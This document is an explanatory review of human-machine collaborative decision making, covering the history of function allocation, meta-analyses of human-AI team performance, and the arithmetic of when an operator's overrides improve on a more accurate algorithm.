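# Human-machine collaborative decision making: who should do what, and where the operator belongs in the loop

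## What is a collaborative decision system, and what is still unknown about it?

In a collaborative decision system, a person and an algorithm work on the same decision. The decision may be a production schedule, a diagnosis, a sales forecast or an aircraft's route, and the algorithm may be anything from a short scoring formula to a large AI model. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), operations research, economics and machine learning have all asked how to divide such decisions between the two. After seventy-five years, they share many terms but agree much less on which division works best.

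If a storm closes a large airport while thirty aircraft are flying towards it, the controllers need to know at once which other airports each aircraft can reach on its remaining fuel, which of those can service that type of aircraft, how much traffic is already due there, and where the new routes would conflict. With four airports to choose from, there are 4³⁰ ways to distribute the aircraft, roughly a billion billion, which is too many to compare by hand. A good optimisation algorithm can rule out most of them in bulk and put a complete plan on the screen within seconds.

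The algorithm ranks the plans using an objective function, the formula by which an optimisation algorithm scores candidate solutions. Here the formula might add up the minutes of delay, add a penalty for each tonne of extra fuel, and exclude any plan in which an aircraft lands below its fuel reserve. The plan with the lowest total ranks first. Suppose a controller has just heard by telephone that one of the four airports has only one working fuel truck. Neither the formula nor the data covers fuel trucks, so the algorithm may well send twelve aircraft there. The controller has private information, which is information relevant to the decision that the algorithm does not receive.

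In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Mary Cummings called optimisation algorithms brittle because they account only for the quantifiable variables that their designers chose in advance. A committee of the US National Academies wrote in the same year that this brittleness arises because sensors and databases cannot supply inputs for every contingency, and because science cannot yet foresee every variable that people may consider important. A designer can add fuel trucks to the next version, but other variables will still be missing. Cummings also pointed out that in a fast-changing situation it is often unclear what "optimal" means, so a robust plan that arrives quickly may serve better than the best-scoring one.

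This gives a reason to expect that the controller sometimes has something to add, but it doesn't prove that the controller's own plan would be better. It also leaves open how often the controller has something to add, and whether the controller can tell those cases from the ones where the algorithm was right.

### The terms

The operator is the person who works with the algorithm, such as a planner, doctor, controller or user of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). An operator is in the loop if nothing happens until they act, so the diversion plan waits for the controller's approval. An operator is on the loop if the system acts unless they stop it, so the new routes go out after thirty seconds if the controller does nothing. An operator is out of the loop if they have no part in the individual decision, though they may have set the rules beforehand or may review the results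 afterwards.

Augmentation and synergy are two standards of success that are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that the person and the machine together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they do better together than either does alone. Many papers, including *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), call synergy "complementarity".

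Suppose that reviewers grade 100 past diversions as right or wrong. Controllers alone get 70 right and the algorithm alone gets 85. When they work together, the controllers override 15 of the algorithm's answers. Five overrides correct an error and ten replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the team scores 85 + 5 − 10 = 80. This is augmentation, because the team gets ten more right than the controllers alone, but not synergy, because it gets five fewer right than the algorithm alone. If ten overrides had corrected errors and five had replaced right answers with wrong ones, the team would have scored 90 and achieved both.

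Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), explain that many studies report the weaker result because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anyone could improve by always agreeing with it. This raises the question of why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, a person should take part at all.

Whether the overrides improved on the algorithm also depends on the measure. Counting right and wrong answers gives every error the same weight. Suppose each of the five errors the controllers corrected would have caused three hours of delay, and each of the ten correct answers they changed to wrong ones caused only twenty minutes. The fifteen overrides then prevented 900 minutes of delay and caused 200, so they improved on the algorithm when measured by total delay.

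### Fitts's list, the ten levels and the four stages

The first systematic attempt to divide such work also concerned air traffic. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked: "What should men do and what should machines do?" The ten psychologists who wrote the report compared the abilities of the two in eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. In shortened form they are:

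| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals, with great and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
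| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

The 1951 report warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. Some of the advantages it listed for people have since moved to machines. In the version of the list that Cummings printed in 2014, machines are better at literal recall, and people are better only at recalling principles and strategies.

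Fitts and colleagues also described four possible systems for the future: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. They were most sceptical of the human monitor. Someone who must take over in an emergency has to understand the traffic at that moment and just before it, and so has to stay alert throughout. But people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and they called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to dispute this view and thought that experiments could settle it.

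Later critics objected to the list as a whole because it leaves out tasks that people and machines can both do well, or that neither can, and because it assigns each task permanently. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and attacked the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argued that giving a task to the machine changes the person's job and creates new strengths and weaknesses that nobody planned. De Winter and Dodou defend the list on limited ground, as a theory that predicts engineers will automate the tasks machines do better. They find that theory simple and mostly correct. They may well be right, but a designer deciding what a controller should do during a storm needs more than a prediction of what engineers usually do.

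The next step was to treat automation as a matter of degree. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote about the remote control of underwater vehicles, where the operator on the surface can hand over varying amounts of the work. Their automation scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic. The table paraphrases the ten-level version that Cummings reprinted in 2014 and adds the operator's place in the loop.

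| Level | What the computer does | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Cuts them down to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Proposes one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | Out of the loop |
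| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | Out of the loop |

A single level is a crude description of a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each stage can have its own level. In the storm, radar and data links may gather the positions and fuel states with no human help, while software predicts the conflicts and offers three plans. The controller then picks one and reads out the new routes over the radio. In that case the first stage is almost fully automatic and the last almost fully manual. Parasuraman and his colleagues also stressed that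 automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which is close to Dekker and Woods's argument against Fitts.

Even with four stages, the scale mainly measures authority, meaning who may put a decision into effect. Suppose that in one control room, the software computes a plan, and the controller looks at it and presses "approve". In another, the controller first limits an airport that has one fuel truck to three arrivals and gives priority to a flight with a sick passenger. The software searches within those limits, the controller moves two aircraft by hand, the software checks the fuel again, and the controller presses "approve". Both systems are at level 5 because they carry out a plan only after approval, even though the second controller also helped build the plan, using information about the fuel truck. Levels 2 to 4 do concern the options, but they record only how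 many the computer puts forward. No level describes a solution that the controller and the software build together.

### The questions left open in 2009

Mary Cummings and Sylvain Bruni took up this gap in 2009, proposing to rate a system separately on three roles. The moderator keeps the decision moving, the generator produces candidate solutions, and the decider chooses or vetoes one. They acknowledged that an engineer can use the scheme to describe a system and to find a likely fault afterwards, but not to determine what to build. They left five questions to later research.

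- Which role matters most? A controller might have full control over the pace of the work and almost none over how the plans come about. Nobody could say whether the one makes up for the other, or whether an answer from one system would hold in the next.
- Which combinations of roles do well in which settings? An emergency in a nuclear plant may leave no time for a person, which is an argument for automating all three roles. But the algorithm may be flawed, and Cummings and Bruni asked whether anybody could ever make such a system safe.
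- Should the roles shift during the work? A controller with two aircraft to divert has time to build the plan. With thirty there may be time only to check it. Somebody, or something, then has to decide when to switch.
- How does collaboration extend to sensing and acting? The three roles cover the middle of the process. What happens to the operator's performance when the balance differs from stage to stage was unknown.
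- What does sharing a decision do to accountability? Strong automation can dull an operator's awareness of critical events and sense of being answerable for them. Working on the solution together might restore both, or it might put the operator at a still greater distance. Cummings and Bruni found very little research either way.

### The problem in 2014 and in 2026

Five years later Cummings based the division of work on the type of task, starting from Jens Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic, such as holding an aircraft on its heading. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, such as the checklist for an engine warning. Knowledge-based behaviour relies on a mental model where no procedure fits. Her example is the captain of the US Airways flight that lost both engines in 2009, who judged the Hudson River a better choice than a nearby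 airport. She added a fourth category, expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge under very different conditions. Uncertainty rises from skill-based behaviour to expertise, and she argued that the case for involving a human in the decision rises with it. Computers can still help at the upper end. On the Hudson flight, the aircraft's control system trimmed the plane and computed the best gliding speed while the captain chose where to land.

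Cummings gave designers a set of questions rather than a formula. Are the sensors reliable enough to match a trained person's skill? Is the uncertainty in the surroundings or the sensors so high that a person has to supervise? Can people make up for weak sensing or reasoning without being overloaded? Can they improve the algorithm's reasoning by guiding it? Can the person and the machine each reduce the other's uncertainty?

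Part of her answer is dated. She put knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now", citing a celebrated 2012 program that recognised objects in unlabelled images with only 15.8 per cent accuracy. Computers have since become capable of such reasoning in many fields. Her argument that they reason badly in unfamiliar situations weakens as models improve. Better models do not weaken her other argument, that some facts never reach the computer. In the storm, even a better model would have no report about the fuel truck unless someone supplied it.

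The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) examines the same problem by looking at the team, and describes the field as still in its infancy. The subject had no settled definition. Participants at a 2012 workshop had explained "intelligent human-machine collaboration" in about a dozen ways, from machines as partners to better mission performance by any means, a definition that full automation could satisfy.

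The committee criticized how engineers had divided the work so far. The National Research Council describes them as either matching tasks to abilities or automating whatever they could and leaving people the rest. Both approaches leave a person to rescue the machine at short notice and with little situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The machine does not always give a warning. According to the National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, the report's fourth chapter, automated systems tend to fail suddenly under overload, whereas human performance declines gradually. This affects whether roles should shift during the work, since a controller can take over in time only if the software signals that it is near its limit. For future research, the committee asked for comparisons of human and computer roles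 in mixed teams, better ways to handle interruptions, and measures of decision quality for the whole system and for each part.

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, assume that people and AI will work together and ask how to structure the work so that the team achieves synergy. Anita Woolley, a co-author, told Carnegie Mellon University that organisations too often frame the issue as "humans versus AI". The paper divides the joint work into reasoning, memory (including who knows what) and attention. In the storm, software could watch every flight without tiring while the controllers investigate any that seem odd. Gonzalez and colleagues want designers to state goals and limits first, assign roles explicitly, decide in advance when a disagreement goes to a person, and train people and systems together. They also argue that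 people must keep ethical authority over consequential decisions, because an AI system cannot bear responsibility. This argument is about who should answer for a decision, so it would hold even where the person made the decision less accurate.

It is doubtful how much of this answers the questions of 2009. The paper is a synthesis and reports no new data. Its main table still lists the strengths and weaknesses of AI beside those of people, as Fitts's did, and adds a column for what the two might do together, so the old objection that these strengths are not fixed still applies. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for synergy is mixed, and that much of it comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. They call for long field studies, shared benchmarks that assess how a team works as well as how accurate it is, and research on how such teams change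 over time. The controller in the storm may have been approving the same software's plans for three years, and a laboratory study lasting an afternoon cannot show whether that makes a person quicker or slower to notice the missing fuel trucks.

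## Do people and machines decide better together?

People usually do better with an AI than without one, but on average the two together do worse than whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found this by combining 420 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). The average covers very different experiments, though, and some researchers think the usual way of running them makes people look like worse partners than they are.

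### The two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. People usually find the papers, read them and copy out the numbers, which takes so long that they seldom update the result. Vaccaro and colleagues gave almost all of this work to AI agents. In June 2026 they assembled a starting set of 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For every paper that passes a full reading, an agent looks up its references and the papers that cite it, so the collection grows with each run. By 26 October this search had produced 15,495 records. One agent screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another read those papers in full, kept 420, and recorded the average scores, their spread, the number of participants and features of each experiment, such as the type of task. The 420 papers supplied 1,955 effects, counting each combination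 of experiment, condition and outcome separately.

The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers in English that reported an original experiment measuring how well people did a task both with and without generative AI. Peer review takes time, so the analysis lags behind the newest models.

The agents can make mistakes, and the checks on them were small. An auditing agent, built on another company's model, re-examined thirty papers at each step. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong averages, spreads or participant numbers. The three researchers also checked thirty papers per step, which they call a sanity check. If the agents had made a serious copying error in one paper in twenty, a sample of thirty would contain none of those errors about a fifth of the time.

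The analysis expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If controllers working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means controllers with the software average 75.3. On the same test, a g of −0.35 means a team averages 3.5 points less than the better of its two members working alone.

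The same three researchers had already done the work by hand in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). The table compares the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly older, non-generative AI | Generative AI only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effects |
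| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effects |

The new estimate of synergy rests on much less evidence than the new estimate of augmentation. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and more than nine in ten of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that did not. Excluding eight of those 54 with unusual results shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero. The estimate of augmentation may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, although another statistical check found no sign of missing studies.

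The comparison is also slightly biased against teams because it measures each team against whichever member scored higher in that experiment. When the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. This bias can't explain much of the loss where the AI scored far higher than the person.

The two analyses agree even though they share almost no experiments, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of which papers the researchers found, and it isn't limited to the weaker AI of the early 2020s. In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from the first half of 2023, which gave some reason to hope for better results. The 2026 estimate gives no sign that the rise continued, but it doesn't show a decline either, because the intervals around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely.

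Still, this is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, because the same people chose the same definitions and statistical model for both analyses. More importantly, an error common to most experiments in the field would affect both. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. If short experiments of that kind understate what people and AI can do together, adding more of them won't correct the estimate.

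Neither average predicts much about a particular control room. In both analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation between effects was due to something other than chance in sampling participants. Some teams did far better than the average and some far worse, so it matters which teams did well and which did badly.

### Which teams did better

In the 2024 analysis, the team's performance depended most clearly on whether the people or the AI did better alone. The team beat the people alone by a g of 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

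In an experiment by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either people or the AI alone on another. Participants from the same pool used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

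Averaging the two scores can't explain the birds, since an average always lies between them. The participants must have followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. That seems plausible, but the experiment did not test it.­

In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from an AI that was stronger than they were.

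The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average effect of teaming was negative for decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number (g = −0.27, from 336 effects). The average was positive for creation tasks, such as writing a text (g = 0.19, from 34 effects), though with so few effects the true value could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person had to choose between the two answers.

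Few experimenters had divided the work in advance. The 2024 analysis contains only three such experiments, with four effects between them:

- Physiotherapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were right 93 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the therapists and 87 per cent for the AI.
- An AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed on the rest. The team scored 84 per cent, the people 67 and the AI 75.
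- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone.

The average of the four effects was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 analysis, which had more studies, found that a division of labour was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence. Testing twenty features that made no difference would produce about one result below 0.05 by chance.

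None of these comparisons shows what caused the better results. Experimenters who divide the work may also choose tasks that divide easily or recruit more skilled participants. The features also overlap. In the 2026 data, the AI alone did much better than people on decision tasks and about as well on creation tasks. Decision tasks may have gone badly in 2024 because they involved decisions, or because the AI was so often the stronger partner. The analyses could not separate these explanations because they examined one feature at a time. To separate them, an experimenter has to keep the task, the people and the model the same and change only the process, as some experiments on dividing a decision into stages do.

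### Whether participants could learn

Most participants in these experiments lacked the experience that a controller gains from years with the same software. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, examined what chances to learn each of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis offered. The typical study lasted one session, with about thirty cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave participants outcome feedback (the right answer after a case). All the effects came from laboratory or online settings.

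Synergy tended to be higher in studies with feedback, averaging 0.12 compared with −0.17 in studies without it, but the interval for the difference just included zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. This would account for a 2024 result in which explanations had no overall effect. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and someone who never learns the outcome can't tell which explanations to trust.

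But the evidence is thin. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 effects, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ in other ways. Only three of the ten tracked performance from case to case. Berger and colleagues also reanalysed three datasets that recorded individual cases, and found that participants learned to follow a more accurate AI only when the task gave them useful signals.

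Feedback at work is often worse than in a laboratory. It may arrive late or depend on luck, and a controller who rejects the software's plan never sees how that plan would have turned out. People may therefore learn less from years of experience than from thirty well-designed trials. Berger and colleagues accept that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. Their result is a good reason to run the missing experiments, but it doesn't yet show that feedback would turn the average loss into a gain.

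### Whether participants could have known the right answer

Many researchers conclude from experiments on AI-assisted decisions that people trust AI too much or too little. According to *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), that conclusion holds only if a perfectly rational participant could work out the best answer from the information provided. The participant would need to know the possible outcomes and actions, how the evidence relates to the outcomes, and how the experimenter will score each choice.

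Their main example is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. An AI predicts whether a flight will be late. Participants know that it is right 80 per cent of the time, but not how often flights are late. They lose 50 cents if they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one.

Whether a participant should follow the AI's warning depends on how common delays are. In a simplified example, suppose the AI is right about 80 per cent of late flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are late, it flags 8 of those and also 18 of the 90 punctual flights. Only 8 of the 26 flagged flights, or 31 per cent, are late, so a participant who sees a warning should still book. If 50 flights in 100 are late, the AI flags 40 late flights and 10 punctual ones. Now 80 per cent of the flagged flights are late, and the participant should not book. A participant who books against the advice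 may therefore be reasoning well from a different guess about how common delays are.

The scoring matters in the same way. With equal penalties, a participant should book whenever the chance of a delay is below 50 per cent. In another version, participants earn 50 cents for booking a punctual flight and 80 cents for avoiding a late one, and lose a dollar for booking a late flight and 50 cents for passing up a punctual one. The threshold then falls to about 36 per cent.

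Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and seven did so in every condition. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same scoring to pay participants and to judge them. Researchers also rarely worked out the best achievable score. If the evidence allows an ideal participant 88 right answers out of 100, a person who gets 80 is eight short of the best achievable score, though 20 short of a perfect one.

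This does not overturn the meta-analyses. If an experimenter randomly gives some people an AI and they score higher, the AI caused the difference, whether or not the instructions were complete. The measured shortfall against the AI alone also stands, but it doesn't establish the common explanation that people reason badly about advice. Some of the shortfall may come from instructions that left them guessing. Better instructions might reduce it, though Hullman and colleagues did not test by how much.

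### Skill in working with AI

Averages also hide differences between participants. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) examines whether some people are better than others at working with AI, and whether these are simply the people who are better at the task. It uses existing data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with a randomly assigned language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

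Their method comes from the scoring of exams. It gives every person a skill and every question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

- Chance of a right answer alone = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))
- Chance of a right answer with AI = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

θ is the person's skill alone, κ is their skill with the AI, β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when the AI is available. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one unit more skill raises that to about 73 per cent. Because many people answered the same questions, the method can distinguish a skilled person from one who got easy questions.

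A model that gave each person separate skills for working alone and working with AI predicted answers better than a model with one skill per person. The correlation between the two skills was 0.34, or 0.64 among participants who answered six questions alone, which gave a better measure of their solo skill. Even at the upper end of the range for that higher estimate, solo skill does not explain 38 per cent of the variation in skill with AI. A manager who chooses operators by how well they plan unaided may therefore miss some of the people who would work best with the software.

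Riedl and Weidmann examined whether skill at working with an AI comes from theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and intends. A language model rated each participant's messages for signs of it, such as telling the AI what it needed to know or questioning a likely mistake. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but not reliably better alone. The link is modest, and the ratings come from the same messages the AI was answering, so it may reflect clearer messages getting better replies rather than theory of mind.

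People alone answered 55.5 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71 per cent and Llama alone 39 per cent. Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, their term for any gain that comes from the joint process, though a gain over people alone is augmentation. The pairs also passed the stricter test of beating the better partner alone, since people with Llama beat people alone and people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone.

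Results in the meta-analyses vary so much that one positive result is compatible with a negative average. It is harder to explain why this result was positive. People were stronger than Llama, and the 2024 meta-analysis also found synergy when the person was the stronger partner. But GPT-4o was stronger than the people it worked with, which usually goes with a loss.

Riedl and Weidmann think conversation made the difference. Participants could ask for the AI's reasoning, challenge it and try again, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. Those teams also did better on average than either the person or the AI alone, but only because people followed the AI when it was right. On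 every question the AI got wrong, people did worse with it than without it. Berger and colleagues list Bansal's experiment as one of ten that gave feedback, so feedback did not protect these participants from the AI's errors.

The two experiments also used different questions, people and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of conversation. Conversation can't be enough by itself, because the 2026 meta-analysis covers only generative AI, much of which people use by chatting, and its average effect is still negative. The result may also not hold with newer models on this kind of question. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are far weaker than the models of late 2026, which would probably answer nearly all of these exam-style questions correctly alone, leaving a partner very little to add.

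## When can a person improve on a more accurate machine?

A person can improve on a more accurate machine if their overrides correct more errors than they introduce. They can do this even if they are less accurate overall, because only their overrides change the result. But when a machine is more accurate, more of its answers are already right, so the person has to choose overrides more carefully.

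### Eight patterns of right and wrong

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes each decision by whether the person's own answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were right. The framework covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. The table lists the results in the order person, machine, final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

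| Pattern | What happened |
|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final answer |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final answer was wrong |
| 101 | Correct override: the person rejected the machine's error |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one |
| 011 | The person accepted the machine's correction |
| 010 | Wrong override: the person rejected the machine's right answer |
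| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final answer was right |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final answer |

The team is right in patterns 111, 101, 011 and 001, and the machine is right in 111, 110, 011 and 010. Subtracting the machine's score from the team's cancels 111 and 011, which appear in both. The same subtraction works for the person. If P stands for the share of cases that follow a pattern, the results are:

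- Team − machine = P(101) − P(010) + P(001) − P(110)
- Team − person = P(011) − P(100) + P(001) − P(110)

An operator who agrees with the software has little reason to submit the opposite answer. If the operator never does so, P(001) and P(110) are both zero. The team then beats the machine if P(101) is greater than P(010), meaning correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. It beats the person if P(011) is greater than P(100), meaning the person accepts corrections more often than they give up right answers. Synergy requires both conditions. If the machine is more accurate than the person, it's enough to compare correct and wrong overrides, since a team that beats the machine also beats the person.

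### A thousand cases

Suppose a person and a machine separately judge the same 1,000 cases, and the person gets 750 right. The table compares a machine that gets 850 right with one that gets 950 right. In both columns, the person corrects 60 per cent of the machine's catchable errors (the cases that only the person got right) and wrongly overrides the machine in 20 per cent of the cases that only the machine got right.

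| | Machine at 85% | Machine at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 720 |
| Only the person right | 100 | 30 |
| Only the machine right | 200 | 230 |
| Neither right | 50 | 20 |
| Correct overrides | 60 | 18 |
| Wrong overrides | 40 | 46 |
| Team right | 870 | 922 |

With the weaker machine, the team gets 870 answers right, compared with 850 for the machine alone. If the person wrongly overrides 40 per cent instead of 20, they lose 80 right answers in total and the team gets only 830. At 30 per cent, the team gets the same number right as the machine alone.

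With the better machine, the same person lowers the score from 950 to 922. To break even, they would have to keep wrong overrides to 7.8 per cent, or 18 cases out of 230. Even if they caught all 30 errors, that limit would rise only to about 13 per cent. To improve on the weaker machine, the person must be more than twice as likely to override it when the two disagree and it is wrong as when they disagree and it is right. With the better machine, they must be more than 7.7 times as likely. The better machine still raises the team's score from 870 to 922, but ignoring the person's overrides would raise it to 950.

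An operator who is right about the machine most of the time may therefore still fail to improve on it. Researchers often look for "appropriate reliance", which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting the machine's corrections more often than rejecting them, and keeping a right answer against bad advice more often than giving it up. The operator whose team scored 830 meets both conditions, having accepted 120 of 200 corrections and kept 60 of 100 right answers. The team still did worse than the machine because there were twice as many corrections to reject as errors to catch, so the operator rejected 80 corrections but caught only 60 errors.

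In the first column, a person who picked the right answer whenever either of the two was right would reach 950. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* uses this ceiling as its standard, and a team that only ever picks one of the two answers can't exceed it. A team that reaches 870 fails by that standard, even though it beats both of its members. The ordinary standard, which only requires beating both members, is more useful for deciding whether to keep an operator, because no operator always picks correctly.

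Even the ordinary standard has limits, as *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out. Nobody can count correct and wrong overrides until the right answers are known, so the count can't help the operator decide the current case. It also leaves out the size of the gain and the resources it requires. Here the person has to judge 1,000 cases to add 20 right answers, which may be worth it for cancer but probably isn't for hotel reviews.

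### Broken legs

A person can correct a more accurate machine only if the person gets some cases right that the machine gets wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace such cases to differences in the information the person and the machine have, or in what they can do with the same information.

The best-known example of private information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he imagined a formula that predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema that evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is. Researchers still call such exceptions "broken leg" cases. The airport with one working fuel truck is another such case if the software keeps sending aircraft there.

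But people also see exceptions where there are none. Someone who hears that the professor has a cold, or seemed tired at lunch, may override the formula with much less reason. Campagner and colleagues therefore require the person to find real exceptions more often than they see false ones.

A broken leg is an easy case because one fact settles the question. Most private information only makes an answer more or less likely, so the operator has to weigh it against the machine's estimate.

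### Why the more confident partner isn't always the one to follow

Two natural rules for combining a person's judgment with a machine's are to follow whichever is more confident and to average their estimates. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that neither rule is safe in every situation, even if both partners judge their own uncertainty perfectly.

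The theorem applies under these assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and the only measure of success is the share of right ones.
- The person and the machine each give a probability, and both are calibrated, so that of the cases given 70 per cent, 70 per cent turn out true.
- A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer. It involves no chance, and whoever chose it had no records of how the partners' errors relate to each other.

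Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate partner. This requirement is much weaker than synergy, but they show that a reliable rule must still follow the same partner every time, except when the other partner is completely certain.

An example built by the method of their proof shows what can go wrong. A controller and a program each estimate how likely each of 82 flights is to be late.

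| Flights | Controller's estimate | Program's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | 100% | Late |
| 36 | 100% | 90% | Late |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | On time |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | On time |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | Late |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | Late |

The controller and the program are both calibrated. The controller gives 40 flights a 90 per cent chance of being late, and 36 of them are late. The controller also gives five flights a 20 per cent chance, and one of them is late. The same holds for the program. If both predict "late" whenever their own estimate exceeds 50 per cent, each gets 77 flights right and five wrong.

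Averaging the two estimates produces eight errors. When one estimate is 90 per cent and the other is 20, the average is 55, so the rule predicts "late" for eight flights that all arrive on time. Choosing the more confident estimate produces the same eight errors, because 90 is further from 50 than 20 is. Either rule gets 74 flights right, fewer than the controller or the program alone.

An estimate of 90 per cent is correct on average over the 40 flights, but it is wrong every time the other partner's estimate is 20 per cent. Calibration describes how reliable each partner is alone, but combining their estimates well requires knowing how reliable one partner is when the other disagrees. The general proof takes any rule that sometimes goes against each partner, constructs situations in which doing so is a mistake, and combines those situations until the rule does worse than every partner alone.

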